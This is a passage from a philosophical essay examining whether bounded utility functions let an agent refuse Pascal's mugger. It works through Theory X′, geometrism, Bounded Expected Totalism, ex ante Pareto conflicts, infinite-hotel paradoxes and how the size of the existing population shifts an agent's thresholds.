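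All this treats the credence as independent of the promise, but in practice larger promises are less believable. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* claimed that credibility falls faster than the stakes rise. The commenter would worry if asked for $5,000 to stop a killing, would be about a tenth as worried if the threat were to kill 1,000 people, and would ignore a threat to kill a million. If the tenth describes credibility, the first comparison doesn't support the claim, because a thousand deaths at a tenth of the credibility is still a hundred times the expected harm of one death. Only ignoring the threat to kill a million implies that credibility falls fast enough.

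Hiller and Hasan test this defence in their own dialogue. Their Pascal lowers his credence as the promise grows. He says that the probability of receiving x days of bliss is 1 divided by 10^6 × (x + 1,000), which makes any single promise worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger asks for the expected value of the whole encounter, and Pascal guesses that the chance of being promised exactly x days is 1/2^x. Then the mugger's boss arrives and claims that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same. The sum of the expected gains now grows without limit, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is so crazy. He can escape by making his probabilities fall exponentially, but the mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal concedes that he has no independent reason for it.

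If Pascal valued no quantity of bliss at more than 10 billion days, the boss's trick would leave the sum at less than a millionth of a day, so his first, fairly natural probabilities would be enough. If only credence or only value declined, it would have to fall implausibly fast to keep the sum small, but neither has to when both decline.

### Whether paying above the threshold is a mistake

If an agent has weighed all this and its credence is still above c/R, it should pay by its own values and beliefs. If we think it shouldn't, we must think its credence is too high, its utilities are wrong, or maximising expected utility is the wrong rule. The small probability can't be the whole objection, because sensible people act on small probabilities all the time.

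*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples of small probabilities that people act on. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of it, yet pilots train for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off. A person voting in a large election may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it. "Planet killer" asteroids strike at a rate of between one in a million and one in ten million per century, yet astronomers look for them. The post suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place for any probability of one in a million or more, but leaves open how to treat probabilities like 10^(−60).

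A low limit on utility makes an agent nearly ignore small chances of doing great good. Suppose a programme could remove a one-in-ten-million risk to eight billion lives. With linear valuation, this is worth 800 lives, or $4 million. An agent whose utility function levels off at 10 billion lives values it at about 440 lives, or $2.2 million. If the function levels off at 1,000 lives, as it must for the agent to refuse the mugger at a probability of one in a million, the agent would contribute 50 cents. It would also give up no more than 50 cents' worth of its time for a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, however much good the better government would do.

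Greaves and MacAskill draw a similar comparison with seatbelts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seatbelt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, so it is no evidence that people would make large sacrifices at such odds. The objection is correct, and it fits the formula. With one life at stake and a probability of one in a million, a precaution is worth at most a millionth of a life. The mugger asks for a thousand times as much, and so has to offer a much larger benefit than a seatbelt provides.

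The essay's other objection to a rule against acting on tiny probabilities is that a driver can divide a journey into single miles, each with a risk so small that the rule would have him leave his seat belt off the whole way. A bounded agent avoids this problem because it never discards a probability, so the value of wearing the belt for 500 separate miles adds up to the value of wearing it for the whole trip.

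The asteroid seems to differ from the mugger in the quality of the evidence. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction would justify action if it came from good astronomical models, whereas the probabilities in a mugging are more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The post's author agrees that this matters, but would discount a poorly supported estimate and then take the result at face value.

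On that approach, a bound matters because the mugger can cancel any fixed discount by promising more to an agent with an unbounded utility function. Under a bound with R = 10^10, reducing a made-up credence from 10^(−12) to 10^(−14) is enough for a refusal. A bound also allows practical reasons for not paying to matter. Early commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that an agent known to pay would attract more muggers. The resulting losses add to c and raise the threshold in proportion, but they would be negligible if 3^^^^3 lives could count in full.

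### Too low or too high

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* raised a dilemma with its author, Alice Blair, about how high to set the bound. The commenter wrote that a bound of practical size "looks rather like scope insensitivity", while one so large that only Knuth's up-arrow notation can express it is "indistinguishable from unbounded in the practical realm".

The agent that would pay 50 cents to protect eight billion people fits the first description. An agent whose remaining value is 3^^^3 lives would fit the second. Its utility is bounded, so in principle it has a probability threshold, but that threshold is far below 10^(−301,030), the weight that Solomonoff's method gives to a story a million bits long. Any story a mugger could tell in a conversation would have a probability above the threshold.

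Much smaller limits have the same effect. Suppose an agent values lives almost linearly up to 10^100. It would then pay five dollars for any chance above about 10^(−103) of saving that many lives. At the credence of Bostrom's Pascal, 10^(−16), a promise of 10^100 lives is worth about 10^84 lives in expectation, so the agent would sacrifice everyone now alive for it. Nick Tarleton made a similar point in 2007 with a figure of 10^50, which he called vastly less forceful than 3^^^^3 but possibly enough to cause the same problem. He also noted that the problem disappears if the upper bound is low enough, and hoped that any realistic utility function would have such a bound.

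Blair answered that the bound is "very far up", above Blair's hopes for humanity in futures where artificial superintelligence goes well, though not wildly higher. Blair added that the piece was meant to fill out a conception of utilitarianism and make it robust in edge cases, not to be practical.

For theoretical purposes that is a good answer. Any finite bound, however high, keeps expected utilities finite, and naming larger numbers eventually stops working. A bounded function may be indistinguishable from an unbounded one in ordinary decisions, which is fine, since we want it to respond to the size of a rescue. But we can't infer from this whether Blair would pay a mugger, because that depends on how much utility a very good future contains compared with five dollars. Because Blair's concern for additional people levels off, a future with an enormous population might count for only a moderate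 multiple of the lives at stake today.

*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, posted two days after Blair's piece, raises the same difficulty. It notes that under a bounded utility function, a bet with a low enough probability is negligible however large the prize, but that it is unclear how low the probability must be, and the bound "could be very high". The post also reports Tarsney's suggestion that, for practical purposes, an agent who is uncertain how much value exists elsewhere may ignore probabilities below about one in a billion. We can convert figures like these into limits on R by asking how large it may be if the agent must refuse to give up 0.001.

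| Agent must refuse at | Source of the figure | Largest R | Largest N at half value or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, as the edge of ordinary prudence | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| One in a billion | Tarsney | 1 million | 2 million |
| 10^(−16) | Bostrom's Pascal | 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 10^(−18) | Yudkowsky, as a ceiling for a random stranger | 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |

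A commenter on the same post argues that an agent can't hold meaningful probabilities much smaller than 2^-n, where n is the number of bits of evidence it has ever taken in, so its utilities shouldn't span a wider range than its probabilities do. This way of choosing the limit is more principled because it doesn't depend on wanting to keep the five dollars, but the resulting limit is far too high to help. Someone who had taken in a single megabyte could have utilities spanning a factor of about 10^2,400,000, and would pay any of the muggers in the table.

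The dilemma leaves out the limits between its two extremes. If the mugger deserves a credence of 10^(−16), an R from 10^10 to 10^13 gives substantial weight to everyone now alive and still leads the agent to refuse. At a credence of 10^(−18), the range extends to 10^15. Someone whose firm judgments concern rescues, disasters and populations about the size of the present one can accept these limits. No such limit is available to someone who gives at least half value to each of 10^24 future people, unless the mugger deserves a credence no higher than 2 × 10^(−27). The number of people who already exist can also change R, and with it the threshold.

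## Whether the bound is on the value of people or on the attitude to risk

An agent's utility function may level off at 10 billion lives for either of two reasons. The agent may hold that each additional person makes the world better by less than the one before, so that no number of people could improve the world beyond a fixed amount. Or it may hold that every additional person with the same welfare makes the world better by the same amount, but use a bounded function of total value when it chooses between risky options. On the second view, how good an outcome is (its value) differs from the number used to calculate expected utility (its utility).

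Both agents refuse the mugger below the same threshold when he promises people with ordinary lives, but they disagree about some outcomes that involve no risk. Suppose one world contains 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another contains 2 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. An agent that thinks additional people add less value might multiply average welfare by the function of population that levels off. This gives 5 billion × 100 = 500 billion for the smaller world and about 9.95 billion for the larger, so the agent prefers the smaller world. An agent that bounds only its utility compares total welfare, which is 1 trillion in the smaller world and 2 trillion in the larger. It prefers the larger world because its utility always rises with total welfare.

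### Limits on the value of additional people

Philosophers proposed diminishing value in the 1980s to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, a problem unrelated to Pascal's Mugging. This is Derek Parfit's name, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), for the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, implies this claim. Ranking them by average welfare avoids it but creates a new problem. *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (Sider 1991) takes an example from Parfit in which Adam and Eve each have a welfare of 100 and could create a hundred people with a welfare of 99. Doing so would lower the average, so the average view implies that they should not, even though all hundred would have wonderful lives.

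Parfit considered limiting the value of quantity and rejected the idea. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, reports that Parfit saw no need to discuss gradually diminishing value separately, because he thought that for large populations it amounts to constant value up to a ceiling. If we limit the value of happy lives but not the badness of suffering, a large enough world with one life of agony for every ten billion happy ones is worse than an empty world, because the value of the happy lives approaches its limit while the suffering keeps adding up. In Parfit's "Absurd Conclusion", the limit applies to each period separately, so the same lives make the world very bad if everyone lives in one century and very good if they live ten billion at a time. Limiting the badness of suffering as well avoids this and supplies the lower bound that an agent needs against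 threats, but then another million people in agony may make almost no difference.

In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) proposed a theory on which population growth has more value when few people exist than when many do. Sider explains that Hurka drew an analogy with animals, since we work hard to save the last few members of a species because there are so few of them. The theory gives each level of average welfare its own curve, which shows how value depends on the size of the population. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because numbers alone can't make up for a very low average. But adding someone whose life is good but below average moves the world to a lower curve, which can make it worse. Hurka accepted this. James Hudson objected that whether it is right to create a happy hermit would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

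Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, gave the idea an exact form. Parfit had called the ideal theory of population "Theory X", and Ng argued that no theory could meet all his requirements. Ng's nearest substitute, Theory X′, multiplies average welfare by

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + ... + k^(n−1),

where n is the number of people and k is a constant between 0 and 1. However large n becomes, f(n) stays below 1/(1 − k), so a huge population with a welfare of 1 can't beat a large one with a welfare of 100. Setting k at 1 − 10^(−10) puts the limit at 10 billion.

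Theory X′ resembles averaging when the population is large, so it shares some of averaging's defects. Arrhenius works out a case with k = 0.9 and one existing person, whose welfare is 100. Adding two people with a welfare of 1 lowers the average to 34, for a total value of about 92 (34 × 2.71). Adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers the average only to 49.5, for a total value of about 94 (49.5 × 1.9). Under Theory X′, it is therefore better to add someone whose life is worse than nothing than to add two people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. Ng did not rely on Theory X′ for impartial comparisons. He recommended the total view for those, and accepted the Repugnant Conclusion that follows from it.

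Sider devised "geometrism" to refute Hudson's claim that every compromise between totals and averages must sometimes count adding a happy person as a loss. Geometrism ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off. It counts the first person's welfare in full, divides the second's by a number r slightly above 1, the third's by r², and so on. It treats people with negative welfare the same way, starting with the worst off. Adding a happy person always makes the world better, but because the weights form a convergent series, a population in which everyone has a welfare of 1 can never be worth more than 1/(1 − 1/r).

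Geometrism unfairly favours people who are already well off. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 50, and the second person's weight is 0.9. Their value is 50 + 45 = 95. If one rises to 59.5 and the other falls to 40, the value becomes 59.5 + 36 = 95.5, although total welfare has fallen and the two are now unequal. Arrhenius shows that one can construct such a case from any population of two or more people with equal, positive welfare. Sider did not advocate the theory, partly because of its consequences for distribution.

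Even a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in general may imply many instances of it. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, start from the judgment that adding a happy present-day professor would not make the world worse, even if the future were vast and most people in it were better off than the professor. For a theory like Ng's to respect this judgment, value must level off so slowly that 10 billion excellent lives are worse than 1.30 trillion lives with 1 percent of their welfare. Under total utilitarianism, just over 1 trillion such lives would be enough.

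This is a problem for anyone who adopted diminishing value to escape the Repugnant Conclusion, but not for someone who adopted it to resist the mugger. If value levels off as fast as the professor judgment allows, the limit in their example is about 2.3 trillion lives. If the population so far has used up little of that limit, the agent pays five dollars only when the probability that the mugger will deliver is above about 4 × 10^(−16). The agent therefore still refuses at 10^(−16), the probability that Pascal assigns in Bostrom's story.

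### One person with an enormous life

A limit on the value of adding people does not limit how much one person's life can be worth. Suppose that 10 billion people exist and Theory X′ has a limit of 10 billion. If one more person has very high welfare, about 63 percent of it counts, with no upper limit on the value this can add. At a credence of 10^(−100), the mugger can succeed by promising a single life worth 1.6 × 10^97 ordinary ones. Geometrism gives even less protection, since the best-off person's welfare counts in full.

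A life may be enormous simply because it is very long. In *Devil at Your Deathbed*, a case in the online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, someone has one year left to live. In exchange for that year, the devil offers ten happy years with a probability of 0.999 and immediate death otherwise, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Someone who values every happy year equally accepts each trade. After 50,000 trades, they have less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die at once.

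The remedy is to let the value of a single life level off too as it gets longer. If the value of T years is 1,000 × T/(1,000 + T), the devil's customer stops after six trades, with a 99.4 percent chance of a million years. This limit alone doesn't protect an agent, because the mugger can go back to promising more people. But if no life can be worth more than some fixed amount and Theory X′ limits the effect of the number of people, the product of the two is also limited.

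In *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, Blair takes this step in reply to a reader who had imagined one copy of a woman called Alice with 3^^^3 units of utility. Blair reports that in an imagined utopia, any improvement seems to approach an optimum, including making one person extremely happy. A commenter wondered whether this impression might come from people's tendency to get used to good things, in which case it would tell us little about how good a life could be. Spears and Stefánsson mention a limit on each person's contribution as a way out for defenders of diminishing value. The drawback is that some enormous gains to people who are already very well off would make the world no better, though they allow that some readers may find this plausible in its own right.

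### Adding up welfare and bounding the result

An agent who uses a bounded function of total welfare needs no separate limit for long or intense lives. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) examines this position under the name Bounded Expected Totalism. The agent converts the total welfare W of each possible outcome into a utility f(W) and maximises expected utility. The function f always rises with W but has an upper and a lower limit. The position would appeal to someone who accepts total utilitarianism about outcomes and expected utility theory about risk, but wants to refuse the mugger.

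Kosonen objects that it violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that a risky option is better overall if it gives everyone affected a better prospect. Suppose a thousand people can either each have a welfare of 1 for certain, or face one toss of a fair coin that gives all of them 2.2 or all of them nothing. If f(W) = 1 − e^(−W/100), the certain option has a utility of 1 − e^(−10), or about 0.99995, and the coin has an expected utility of 0.5 × (1 − e^(−22)), or about 0.5. The agent therefore chooses the certain option, although the coin gives each person a higher expected welfare, 1.1 rather than 1.

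The choice depends on how many people receive the same offer:

| People | Utility of 1 each for certain | Expected utility of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0109 |
| 16 | 0.1479 | 0.1484 |
| 17 | 0.1563 | 0.1560 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.50000 |

For sixteen people the agent tosses the coin, and for seventeen it doesn't. Nothing about any one person's prospects has changed.

The limit in this example is deliberately low. If the function levels off at 10 billion, the agent switches at about 909 million people, so its choices about ordinary rescues would match the interests of the people concerned. If the function levels off at 1,000, as it must for the agent to refuse a mugger at odds of one in a million, the agent switches at 91 people. A lower limit protects better against muggers but conflicts with ex ante Pareto more often.

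### Denying that expected welfare measures what is better for a person

A defender can deny that the coin flip is better for anyone. A sensible person might prefer a sure welfare of 1 to an even chance of 2.2 or nothing, and might be right to. Ex ante Pareto would then give no reason to choose the coin flip.

The strength of this reply depends on what the numbers mean. Kosonen discusses a suggestion by the philosopher John Broome that our scale of welfare may get its meaning from how we weigh gains and losses under risk. On that account, calling the better life 2.2 implies that an even chance of it is better for the person than a sure 1, so the reply contradicts itself. To avoid this, the reply needs a measure of welfare that is independent of risk, such as one based on the intensity and duration of happiness.

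Even with such a measure, the reply doesn't remove the conflict. Kosonen's two-person case can be extended to the same thousand people. In the first arrangement, everyone gets 1 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. In the second, 500 people get 1 on heads and the other 500 get 1 on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of getting 1 in both arrangements, so no attitude to risk could make one of them better for anybody. But the first has an expected utility of about 0.5, and the second has a certain utility of 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.993. If everyone's prize in the first arrangement is raised to 1.01, that arrangement becomes better for all thousand people, since each has the same chance of a larger prize, but the agent still strongly prefers the second.

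Some people will think the agent is right to divide the risk. If everyone alive had to face an even chance of death, flipping a separate coin for each person would be far better than flipping one for everyone, because humanity would survive. But that is mostly because the survivors could have descendants and rebuild, and these benefits should be included in the total from the start. When the outcomes contain nothing beyond the thousand prizes, it's harder to see why it should matter whether people win together.

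Kosonen also proves that any bounded utility function will sometimes conflict with what is better for the only person affected. Suppose Alice can either stay as she is or toss a fair coin to gain or lose a fixed amount of welfare, and her choice affects nobody else's welfare. Now vary other people's total welfare. If the toss were at least as good overall at every total, each equal step up in welfare would add at least as much utility as the step before, so utility would have no upper limit. If staying as she is were at least as good at every total, the same reasoning in reverse would mean utility had no lower limit. So if utility has both limits, the toss is worse overall at some totals and better at others. Other people's welfare doesn't change whether the toss is better for Alice, so at some totals the overall ranking must conflict with what is better for her.

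John Harsanyi proved in a theorem published in 1955 that overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if expected utility theory applies both to what is better for each person and to what is better overall, and if ex ante Pareto holds. If the weights are equal and there is no limit on the number of people, overall utility has no limit either.

Giving people unequal weights could keep the sum finite, as in the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., but each weight would have to belong permanently to a particular person. Alice might always count for a hundred times as much as Bea. Under the functions that level off, by contrast, a person counts for less because many others exist, whoever they are. Hong and Russell (2024) discuss fixed weights, which economists call social discounting, in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* and find them "wildly unfair".

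Theory X′ does better than Bounded Expected Totalism in the coin example. With the same thousand people in every outcome, it multiplies average welfare by a fixed number, so an agent who maximises its expected value prefers the coin's expected welfare of 1.1 to a sure 1. But when the number of people is uncertain, Theory X′ can conflict with what is best for the people affected. Suppose a fair coin determines whether Alice is alone or shares the world with 10 trillion others, and the limit on the multiplier is 10 billion. A change in her welfare counts in full if she is alone and at about a thousandth if she isn't. A gamble in which she gains 100 in the crowded world and loses 1 in the empty one is excellent for her and doesn't affect anyone else, but it is worse overall according to Theory X′.

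### Paradoxes for unbounded totals

The remaining reply is to give up ex ante Pareto, and Hong and Russell describe two ways to do so. One may think that only the overall pattern of good and bad lives matters, not which person has which life. Or one may care about how things turn out for particular people but not about the risks they face beforehand. Hong and Russell say the first view also resolves several other puzzles about infinite populations. The second can rank a small risk of harm to everyone as worse than a larger risk of the same harm, which is unsettling. Hong and Russell also show that ex ante Pareto causes trouble for people whose utilities have no limit.

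One of their paradoxes involves a hotel with infinitely many guests, each capable of unlimited happiness. The owner can give the guest in room n 2^n units of happiness for certain, so room 1 gets 2, room 2 gets 4 and so on. Or he can toss a coin until it lands heads and give every guest 2^k units if that happens on toss k. Each guest's expected happiness from the coin is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + ..., which is infinite, so the coin seems better for every guest. Yet whenever the tosses stop, only finitely many guests are better off than under the certain option, each by a finite amount, and infinitely many are worse off. If heads comes on toss 3, everyone gets 8, while the guests from room 4 onwards would have had at least 16. So the certain option seems sure to turn out better.

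This relies on unlimited happiness and on expected happiness as the measure of what is better for a guest. *Two Teams*, another of their cases, needs neither. The prize is a single cake. The guests form a Red Team and a Blue Team, each with infinitely many groups, and group n of each team has 2^(n²) members. The owner tosses a coin until it first lands heads. In the game "One Team Wins", another coin picks a team, and heads on toss n gives a cake to everyone in that team's group n. In "Both Teams Can Win", heads on the first toss gives nobody a cake, and heads on toss n + 1 gives one to everyone in group n of both teams. A member of group n has a chance of 1/2^(n+1) in either game, so the games are equally good for every guest. The numbers of cakes are not equal:

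| First heads on toss | One Team Wins | Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

One Team Wins gives out more cakes whatever happens. It is therefore better according to statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better in every possible case. But ex ante Pareto implies that the games are equally good.

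Hong and Russell generalise this into a theorem that ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance are inconsistent with two weak principles about compensation. The first is that greater gains to some people can make up for a loss to others. The second is that, for a single person, a good enough benefit in one event can make up for losing a benefit in another event that is no more likely. Someone who denies compensation between people must weight them unequally or hold that hardly any outcome is better than another. On the most extreme version, they couldn't even say that the world is better if someone muddies their shoes to save a drowning child. Someone who denies compensation within a life may have to rank a chance of one cake above twice the chance of a hundred.

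An agent whose utility is a bounded function of the total prefers One Team Wins, because more cakes always mean more utility. The agent satisfies statewise dominance and both compensation principles in this case, but violates ex ante Pareto. An unbounded total utilitarian must also give something up, so a conflict with an attractive principle can't by itself count against the bound. Such a conflict doesn't favour ignoring tiny probabilities instead, either. Hong and Russell imagine a fair lottery with a million tickets, one for each of a million people, and a cake as the prize. If a one-in-a-million chance counts for nothing, the lottery is no better than nothing for anyone, though somebody is certain to get a cake.

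Bounded Expected Totalism can violate ex ante Pareto with seventeen people and a coin, whereas the conflict in *Two Teams* needs infinitely many groups. If the hotel had only ten groups in each team, heads on toss 11 would give cakes to both tenth groups in Both Teams Can Win and to nobody in One Team Wins, and the conflict would disappear. A total utilitarian with no bound can therefore respect ex ante Pareto whenever the number of people who might be affected has a known limit, but an agent who takes the mugger seriously has already admitted that it might be any finite number.

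## Why it matters how many people already exist

So far, the function that levels off has counted only additional people, starting from zero today. But if each person adds less value because many others exist, those others should include everyone now alive, the dead, and anyone living in a distant galaxy. The agent is then already part of the way up the curve, and the agent's position on it affects both how much a mugger can offer and how much the agent loses by accepting.

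### When the price is also paid in people

Suppose the mugger asks for lives instead of money. He will create a vast population if the agent lets k people die. Let n be the number of people who exist, all with equally good lives. As before, no promise can add more than the remaining value, R. The sacrifice costs about k times the marginal value (the value of one person more or less), provided that k is small enough for that value to stay roughly constant. A large enough promise therefore succeeds if

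p × (remaining value ÷ marginal value) > k.

When many people already exist, adding or sacrificing one person hardly changes the agent's utility. The choice therefore depends on how many present lives the best possible promise would be worth if the mugger were certain to keep it.

Two functions with the same limit B can have very different ratios, such as the exponential function, B(1 − e^(−n/N)), and B(1 − 1/(1 + n/N)), which is the leveling-off function when B equals N. The marginal value is the derivative in each case.

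| Function | Remaining value | Marginal value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | B e^(−n/N) | (B/N) e^(−n/N) | N |
| Levelling off | BN/(N + n) | BN/(N + n)² | N + n |

The limit B cancels out. Under the exponential function, remaining value and marginal value shrink at the same rate, so the ratio is always N. Under the function that levels off, marginal value shrinks faster than remaining value, and the ratio grows with the population. With N at 10 billion and a mugger whose credibility is 10^(−12), the two agents would give up at most this many lives:

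| People who exist | Exponential | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 10^15 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 10^20 | 0.01 | 100 million |

(Giving up 0.01 lives means accepting a 1 percent chance that one person dies.) If the mugger asks for a million lives, the agent whose utility levels off refuses when few other people exist and agrees when 10^20 do. With 10^20 people and B at 10 billion, the agent has only about 1 unit of utility left to gain, but a million lives are worth only 10^(−14) units, less than a 10^(−12) chance of gaining that 1 unit. A promise of about 1.01 × 10^18 people is enough to persuade it, barely more than the 10^18 that an agent with linear valuation would require.

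The same reasoning applies to five dollars if the agent values money only for the lives it can save. Five dollars is then worth 0.001 lives, and the threshold probability is 0.001/(N + n). Once more than about 10 trillion people exist, this agent pays Bostrom's mugger, whose credibility is 10^(−16). Nobody knows how many people there are. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, could contain 10^23 human beings. If that many already live there, the threshold is 10^(−26).

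### When the price is something else

An agent may instead give the five dollars a fixed utility of 0.001, perhaps because it would enjoy the coffee they buy. The agent is then harder to mug in a world with more people, because the mugger can offer less utility while the utility of the five dollars stays the same. If the utility function levels off at 10 billion, the threshold probability for paying is 10^(−13) in an almost empty world and one in a thousand in a world with 10^20 people.

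But such an agent would rather keep five dollars than save a life, and this preference becomes extreme when many people exist. If there are 10^20 people, it would rather keep the five dollars than save 10^16 of them. A shrewd mugger would in any case ask for lives, or for money that would otherwise save lives.

Threats work differently, because utility can fall much further in a happy world, which makes an agent there much easier to threaten than one in a miserable world. Ghatanathoah asked on LessWrong how a bounded utility function works for an agent who doesn't know how close to the bound it is. A similar question arises for two agents with the same bounded function, one living in a utopia and the other in a world full of misery. Suppose utility levels off at 10 billion for good lives and at minus 10 billion for bad ones, and the mugger demands a payment worth 0.001 lives. With 10^20 happy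 people, a threat can take utility from near the top of the range to near the bottom, so the agent gives in at any credence above about 5 × 10^(−34). With 10^20 miserable people, utility is already near the bottom, and the threshold is 10^(−23).

### Functions that ignore a known background

Under the exponential function, the number of people who already exist makes no difference to any of the agent's choices about creating or saving people, including what it will give up to do so. Among functions that always increase with the number of people, only linear and exponential ones have this property, assuming that the agent maximises expected utility.

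To see why, let d(b) be the value of the next person when b people exist. Compare one additional person for certain with a chance q of two additional people. The agent is indifferent when

d(b) = q × (d(b) + d(b + 1)).

If the size of the background makes no difference, q must be the same for every b, so the ratio d(b + 1)/d(b) must equal a constant, k. Each person is then worth k times as much as the one before. If k is 1, the function is linear. If k is above 1, each person adds more than the last and utility has no upper limit. If k is below 1, the values form the geometric series that Ng used in Theory X′, and the total approaches a limit. All three functions pass the test for every gamble, not only this one, because adding b people to each outcome multiplies every difference in utility by k^b, which leaves the agent's ranking of gambles unchanged.

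The function that levels off fails because an agent using it chooses differently depending on how many people already exist. If nobody else exists, the agent prefers creating 10 billion people for certain to a 40 percent chance of creating a trillion. If 10^20 people already exist, it takes the gamble. The exponential agent with N at 10 billion takes the gamble only if the chance of creating a trillion is above 63 percent, however many others exist.

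An exponential utility function can avoid dependence on the background population, but it has no lower bound if bad lives can outnumber good ones without limit. Suppose that one bad life cancels one good one, so that n is the number of good lives minus the number of bad ones. Russell considers the function U(n) = −2^(−n), which halves the value of each successive person. When n is zero or more, utility stays between −1 and 0. An agent with this function prefers one happy life for certain to a fair coin that gives two or none. If the background makes no difference, subtracting one from every figure can't reverse the preference, so the agent also prefers zero for certain to a coin that gives one or minus one, and so on downwards. Each step down must therefore lower utility by more than the step before, so utility falls without limit, reaching −1,024 at n = −10.

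The exponential agent is therefore open to threats, and far more open than an agent with linear valuation:

| Agent's credence | Bad lives the mugger must threaten: linear | Exponential, N = 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−16) | 10 trillion | 69 billion |
| 10^(−100) | 10^97 | 2 trillion |

These are the numbers needed to extract 0.001 lives, and they are the same in every world. The linear function is unbounded in both directions, so no function that ignores a known background has both an upper and a lower limit once bad lives count. Russell proves a version of this without assuming expected utility theory. The proof assumes stochastic dominance (the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some). It also assumes that a sufficient improvement in one place can make up for a loss in another, that a sufficient loss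 can likewise outweigh an improvement, and that a coin flip between a good and a bad outcome is always good, bad or neutral. Finally, it assumes that if two options are equally good unless some event occurs, their ranking depends only on how they compare if it does. Any theory that meets these conditions and ignores a known background is fanatical about gains or about losses. Fanaticism about gains is the view that for any sure good and any probability, however small, some vastly greater good at that probability is better. Fanaticism about losses is the view that any certain loss is better than a tiny chance of some vastly greater one.

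One way out is to total good and bad lives separately, instead of cancelling them against each other, and let the value of each total level off. Utility then has both an upper and a lower limit. But with exponential functions and N at 10 billion, a background of 100 billion happy people would divide the value of every further happy life by about 22,000 without changing the badness of suffering. The background would therefore still matter, because an agent in the happier universe would care much more about preventing misery than about creating happiness.

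Russell describes another model, which adds a bounded function of what happens nearby to a bounded function of what happens far away. A distant population adds the same value to every nearby option, so it can't affect how they rank. The drawback is that additional people on one side of the boundary can't make up for people lost on the other. Suppose both functions level off at 10 billion people, with 8 billion living nearby and 10^20 far away. No number of additional people far away could then compensate for losing four people here. The boundary is also hard to place. If "nearby" means near the person choosing, people in different galaxies will disagree about which outcome is better overall. If every galaxy has its own limit, a mugger who can create galaxies faces no overall limit.

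### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Average utilitarianism faces the objection Hudson raised against Hurka, that the value of a new life would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024) traces this "Egyptology objection" to McMahan (1981) and Parfit (1984). The objection rests on separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to which option is better.

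A bounded function of the total population faces the same objection, though the Egyptians are too few to matter much. Suppose 100 billion people have lived and the function levels off at 10 billion. The ratio is then 110 billion, and discovering another million Egyptians would raise it by about one part in 110,000. That could change a decision only if the options were almost exactly tied. Distant galaxies are a more serious problem because they might contain enough people to raise the ratio a billionfold.

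Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that greatly improving the hundreds of millions of lives now in extreme poverty could not be trivial just because many good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies. A defender can answer that "trivial" means little when the value of every alternative has shrunk as well. With 10^20 people in the background, the function that levels off is very nearly linear for gains of up to 10^18 people, so the agent would make the same choices about poverty as under linear valuation. Tarsney and Thomas prove much more general results of this kind in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020). As the unaffected population grows, many theories on which the value of a world is not a simple sum converge to theories on which it is. Average utilitarianism, for example, approaches the view that a new life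 is good if its welfare is above the background average.

This answers the complaint about poverty, but it is unwelcome to someone who adopted the bound to resist muggers. If an agent's utility is almost linear up to 10^18 people, a mugger can easily exploit it with claims about as many as 10^18 people.

Beckstead and Thomas have a stronger case, in which the shrinking doesn't cancel out. The size of the background is uncertain, and the agent's options succeed in different circumstances. With numbers chosen for a function that levels off at 10 billion, and leaving out our own population for simplicity, it might look like this:

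| | Galaxy inhabited (probability 0.5) | Galaxy empty, rare coincidence (5 × 10^(−13)) | Galaxy empty otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the distant galaxy | 10^23 | 0 | 0 |
| Good bet creates here | 10^35 | 0 | 0 |
| Long shot creates here | 0 | 10^23 | 0 |

The good bet is a trillion times as likely as the long shot to create people, and it would create a trillion times as many. But it can succeed only when the galaxy is inhabited and utility is already within 0.001 of its limit, so its expected gain is less than 0.0005. The long shot can succeed when the galaxy is empty, and its expected gain is 0.005. The agent therefore prefers the long shot, even though neither bet affects the distant people or the chance that they exist.

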